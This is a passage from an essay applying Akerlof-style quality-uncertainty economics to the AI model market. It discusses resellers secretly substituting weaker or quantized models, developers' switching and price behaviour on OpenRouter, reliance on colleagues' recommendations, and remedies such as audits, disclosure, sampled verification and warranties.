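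In another case, a service sold as GPT-4o mini appeared to be Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. The two models score 44.6% and 42.9% on a test of graduate-level science, so a buyer who knew the official score would need about 5,400 such questions to detect the difference reliably. On competition mathematics they score 14.4% and 3.3%, so about 42 questions would be enough. A buyer who only asked the service for ordinary help would have had little chance of noticing the substitution.

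Many of the researchers who wrote the 187 papers were presumably better at judging models than most people. The audit shows that technical knowledge doesn't protect buyers who have no reason to run a test. It doesn't show that any particular paper's results are wrong, or that its authors noticed nothing.

### What developers buy

If any buyers' choices reveal model quality, those of software developers should. Developers can send the same thousand saved requests to two models, count the failures and switch by changing a line of code.

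In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied purchases through Microsoft's Azure and OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of models. Demand on OpenRouter shifted quickly to new models. The ten most popular models of December 2025 had about 60% of all use, and none of them existed that February. Developers also paid for more capable models where capability was likely to matter. On a capability index from 0 to 1, the average model used for programming scored 0.51, compared with 0.32 for translation. Most use was still well below the frontier, with the 90th percentile at about 0.6 while the best model scored above 0.7.

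When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet immediately fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose. Use of other companies' leading models hardly fell. Developers may have tested the new version and found it better, or they may have trusted Anthropic and picked the higher version number. The speed of the switch doesn't show which happened, since a developer can run a test in an afternoon. A marketplace could find out whether customers can tell the difference by offering some of them the old and new versions under code names.

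*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that developers kept using Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B after newer Qwen models came out. The paper suggests that companies may stay with a version because they have already tested their prompts and controls on it. So customers may notice that another model is stronger and still not switch.

Prices are a poor guide to capability. Across 152 models, Demirer and colleagues found that each extra point on a 100-point capability index was associated with a price about 4% higher, but capability alone explained only 10% of the variation in prices. Models with similar scores could differ in price by a factor of up to 100. Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed ones of similar capability, and a 2026 version of the study reports the same discount. Yet open-weight models' share of use rose from about 25% in January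 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% in December.

Developers may pay more for closed models because, like the lager drinkers, they favour brands they know. But the closed models may also be better in ways the index misses, and buying directly from Anthropic or Google at least avoids the risk of a dishonest reseller. Akerlof listed brand names among the institutions that counteract uncertainty about quality, because a company with a known brand has a reputation to lose. Developers may be paying part of the premium for that assurance.

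Buyers respond much more to price when choosing among sellers of the same open model than when choosing among models. Across models, *State of AI* (2026), another analysis of OpenRouter data, associates a 10% lower price with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. Among sellers of the same open model, Demirer and colleagues' estimate implies about 12% more. The second figure may be too high, because OpenRouter automatically sends some requests to cheaper sellers. Still, it suggests that customers treat these sellers as interchangeable, although the Llama audit showed that they often aren't. A seller can cut costs through quantization and lower its price without telling customers that it has quantized the model.

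### Whether expert buyers protect everyone else

Consumers' choices reveal much less about model quality. More than nine in ten ChatGPT users pay nothing, so they have no price to react to, and most of them probably use whichever model the company has made the default. GPT-5's use rose because OpenAI made it the default, so the rise is evidence of what OpenAI thought of the model rather than what users thought.

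An optimist would argue that ordinary users don't need to judge models themselves, because they could rely on developers, reviewers and benchmarks. Few people can assess a car's brakes, but reviewers and safety agencies can, and manufacturers can't build a worse car for everyone else. A pessimist would say that the market rewards what most buyers notice, which is brand, price and a pleasant manner.

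The optimist's argument works only if experts' findings reach other buyers, and the evidence on this is thin. Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, interviewed eight computer science researchers about how they choose models. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from colleagues and others they trusted, and one put the share at 90%. Five had known little or nothing about leaderboards. One started using ChatGPT because it was the first model to catch on in the lab. Several waited for others to try a new model first, and tended to keep a model once they found one that was good enough.

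Recommendations can spread an expert's knowledge with little effort, but someone has to test the models. If everyone in a lab copies everyone else, ten satisfied users may reflect only one person's brief test. All eight researchers also distrusted leaderboards but used them as a rough guide, and they all preferred arenas to fixed benchmarks, partly because arenas use real people's requests. So the experts who are supposed to guide the public rely partly on the public's votes. Eight people recruited mostly through one university can't represent the profession, but a larger survey could usefully ask how many researchers had compared two models on their own work before choosing one.

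Expert buyers' choices are also a useful guide for other users only if both groups want the same things. A programmer's choice of model is evidence of how well it writes code, but not much evidence of whether it flatters a lonely teenager. The comparison with cars also fails where a company can serve different models to different customers. The optimist is probably right about programming, where buyers can measure results and do move to new models. For medical advice, companionship and safety, a large market share is only weak evidence of a model's quality.

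### What could make quality visible

Audits are the easiest remedy for model substitution. They cost a few cents each, so a consumer group could run them daily. A dishonest seller's best defence is to recognise the audit questions and send only those to the real model. Cai and colleagues list this among the likely attacks. Auditors can make it harder by changing their questions often and sending them from ordinary accounts.

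Exposure also deters resellers only if it harms them, and an owner who can quickly reopen under another name has little reputation to lose. Of the 17 resellers that Zhang and colleagues identified, 15 were run by individuals who gave no clear information about who they were, and four had already closed.

Sellers could be required to disclose a model's exact version, precision and reasoning setting. Developers could then learn before buying some of what is otherwise hard to judge even after use. If buyers could check these disclosures, honest sellers would want to make them, and buyers would have reason to be wary of sellers who didn't. But most consumers don't know what "4-bit" means. They would learn more from a sentence such as "this version fails one task in eight, and the full version one in ten".

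A model's developer can check the companies that sell it, as the Kimi Vendor Verifier does for one family of models, according to *Broken on Arrival* (2026). Hardware can provide a stronger guarantee. Cai and colleagues discuss chips with a protected area that can certify which model is running inside it, but this works only if sellers install them. Mathematical proofs that a computation was done correctly have been too slow. Gao and colleagues cite one that took 41 minutes for a single prediction by a small image model.

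*IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes verifying only a random sample of requests. If a seller cheats on 10% of requests and each check is reliable, 29 checks have a 95% chance of catching the seller. All these methods certify that customers get the model they paid for, not that the model is good.

A warranty makes the seller pay for bad results, so the buyer doesn't need to know which model produced them. Suppose a task costs a seller 20 cents with a strong model that fails 5% of the time, and 1 cent with a weak model that fails 15% of the time. The weak model saves 19 cents per task but causes one extra failure in every ten tasks, so the seller will prefer the strong model only if each failure costs it more than $1.90. Refunding a price of 25 cents would be far too little. If customers discover only half of the failures, the seller must pay more than $3.80 for each one they discover.

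In a laboratory experiment, Dulleck and Kerschbamer had people play buyers and sellers of a credence good. Making sellers liable for inadequate service improved the results a great deal. Letting buyers verify which service they had received helped much less, and letting sellers build a reputation had little effect. These results are a reason not to expect too much from audits alone, although the players were trading an abstract service rather than a chatbot subscription.

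A warranty works only if both sides can recognise a failure. A court or an automatic test can establish that a website doesn't load or that a legal deadline is wrong, but a customer could claim that any condolence note was cold. Liability also does little about harm that nobody discovers, such as Ana's missing photos.
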